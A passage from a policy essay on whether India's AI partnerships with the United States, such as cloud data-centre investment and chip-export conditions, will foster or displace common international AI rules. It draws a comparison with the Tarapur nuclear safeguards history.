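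Large exporters have started with management procedures. Infosys, for example, obtained certification in 2024 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification can reassure a European client, but it does not prove that a particular product meets the Act's requirements. A company that sells only in India has much less reason to seek it.

Indian regulators have not copied the EU's AI Act, but privacy law is a more encouraging precedent for the EU. India passed its data protection law in 2023, seven years after the EU adopted its own. Both laws cover foreign companies that serve people in their territory, but India's gives its government much broader exemptions. If AI follows the same pattern, India will borrow some European ideas late and change them considerably.

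### Data centres and chips in India

American cloud companies have committed large sums to India. In October 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. That December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion by 2029 and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, although Amazon's figure covers all its businesses in India.

India's February 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services sold abroad from Indian data centres. The companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. This requirement brings some business to local firms, but it doesn't give the government the right to examine the models that run in the data centres.

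American conditions still apply after the chips arrive. A buyer in India cannot pass controlled chips on to a Chinese company without permission from the US government. Brookings notes that partner countries in the American AI Exports Program can keep sensitive data within their borders, which protects privacy but not supply. The June order covered transfers inside a foreign country as well as exports to it, so running Fable 5 in Visakhapatnam would not by itself have exempted it from the order.

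Malaysia, which hosts many foreign data centres, warned the UN in September that countries should not host them without a say in decisions about AI. According to Prokerala, its foreign minister wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", and objected to leaving them with the strain on their water, energy and land while most of the profits went elsewhere.

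His warning fits India fairly well, because the new data centres will mainly serve foreign cloud companies. But a host government has leverage before construction starts. A one-gigawatt site could power about 700,000 H100 chips. A 5% share for public use would give India around 35,000, nearly as many processors as the IndiaAI Mission had by October 2026. India could also require operators to report serious incidents and admit inspectors from any future AI agency. Companies might then choose another country, so India would be better placed if Malaysia and other hosts asked for the same terms.

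### Two possible outcomes

On a more hopeful view, partnerships create things that a later multilateral body could use, as the ITU's pilot with India is meant to do. India is one of ten pilot countries from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf, and contributes its experience with shared compute, open datasets and digital public infrastructure. At a workshop in New Delhi on 9 October, participants discussed what would be needed for an AI "sandbox" where developers could check a system for fairness, robustness and safety before offering it to the public.

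If several pilot countries used the same tests, an evaluator in Kenya could interpret a result from India. Officials would also get to know their counterparts, which helps when something goes wrong. But the pilot is still being planned, and it focuses on using AI in areas such as farming and health. Tests for those uses, such as whether a crop-advice system works in Marathi, do not show whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack.

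Nuclear history supports the view that technology partnerships can help produce common rules, but it also shows that a supplier's change of terms can seriously disrupt them. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, with fuel for 30 years. The deal included safeguards, and in 1971 the two governments handed inspections over to the IAEA. The United States made similar arrangements for inspections in Japan and other customer countries, so bilateral deals helped build the common system. After India's 1974 nuclear test, however, Congress passed a law that demanded inspections of all India's nuclear facilities. India refused, and American deliveries stopped. France took over as supplier in the 1980s, and the IAEA continued to inspect the plant.

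Inspections at Tarapur could move to an international agency because the original deal provided for inspections and the agency already existed. India's AI partnerships include no inspection rights, and there is no equivalent agency for AI. Shared tests and trained staff would still be useful, but an inspection system would require a new agreement.

The less hopeful answer is that a government with a good supplier loses interest in common rules. It may prefer a private exemption to a general right and avoid supporting anything the supplier opposes. Patel reports that the pro-growth statement 35 countries signed in Washington in June also supported wider access to compute. Helberg said that the future would belong to whoever built first, not whoever regulated first. Countries that want American chips can infer that they are expected not to push for regulation, even if no contract requires this.

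But dependence does not always have this effect. Several members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, signed the September Call. India had joined the group in February, but membership did not protect its users from the June order. A partner that learns its status guarantees little may become more interested in common rules.

Several developments over the next few years would help to distinguish the two outcomes.

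| What to watch | Partnerships lead to common rules if | Partnerships replace them if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Partners use the same methods and share results with other states | The supplier shares results only with chosen customers |
| Access to models | Written criteria apply to every state that meets them | The supplier decides case by case |
| Data-centre contracts | Operators must report incidents and admit outside inspectors | Contracts cover only land, power and tax |
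| Diplomacy | Partners support common rules even when their supplier objects | Partners drop such proposals after they gain access |

Access to models is currently closer to the right-hand column. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Foreign governments therefore cannot tell what they would have to do to qualify.

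Diplomacy is the hardest evidence to interpret, because Washington is more likely to give access to governments that already agree with it. Comparing partners with other countries would therefore exaggerate the effect of partnership, and following the same country over time is better. Narendra Modi called for common standards and testing frameworks at the G7 in June, when India was still seeking access to Mythos 5. If India gets that access and its delegates still press for common tests at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, it will seem more plausible that partnerships produce common rules.
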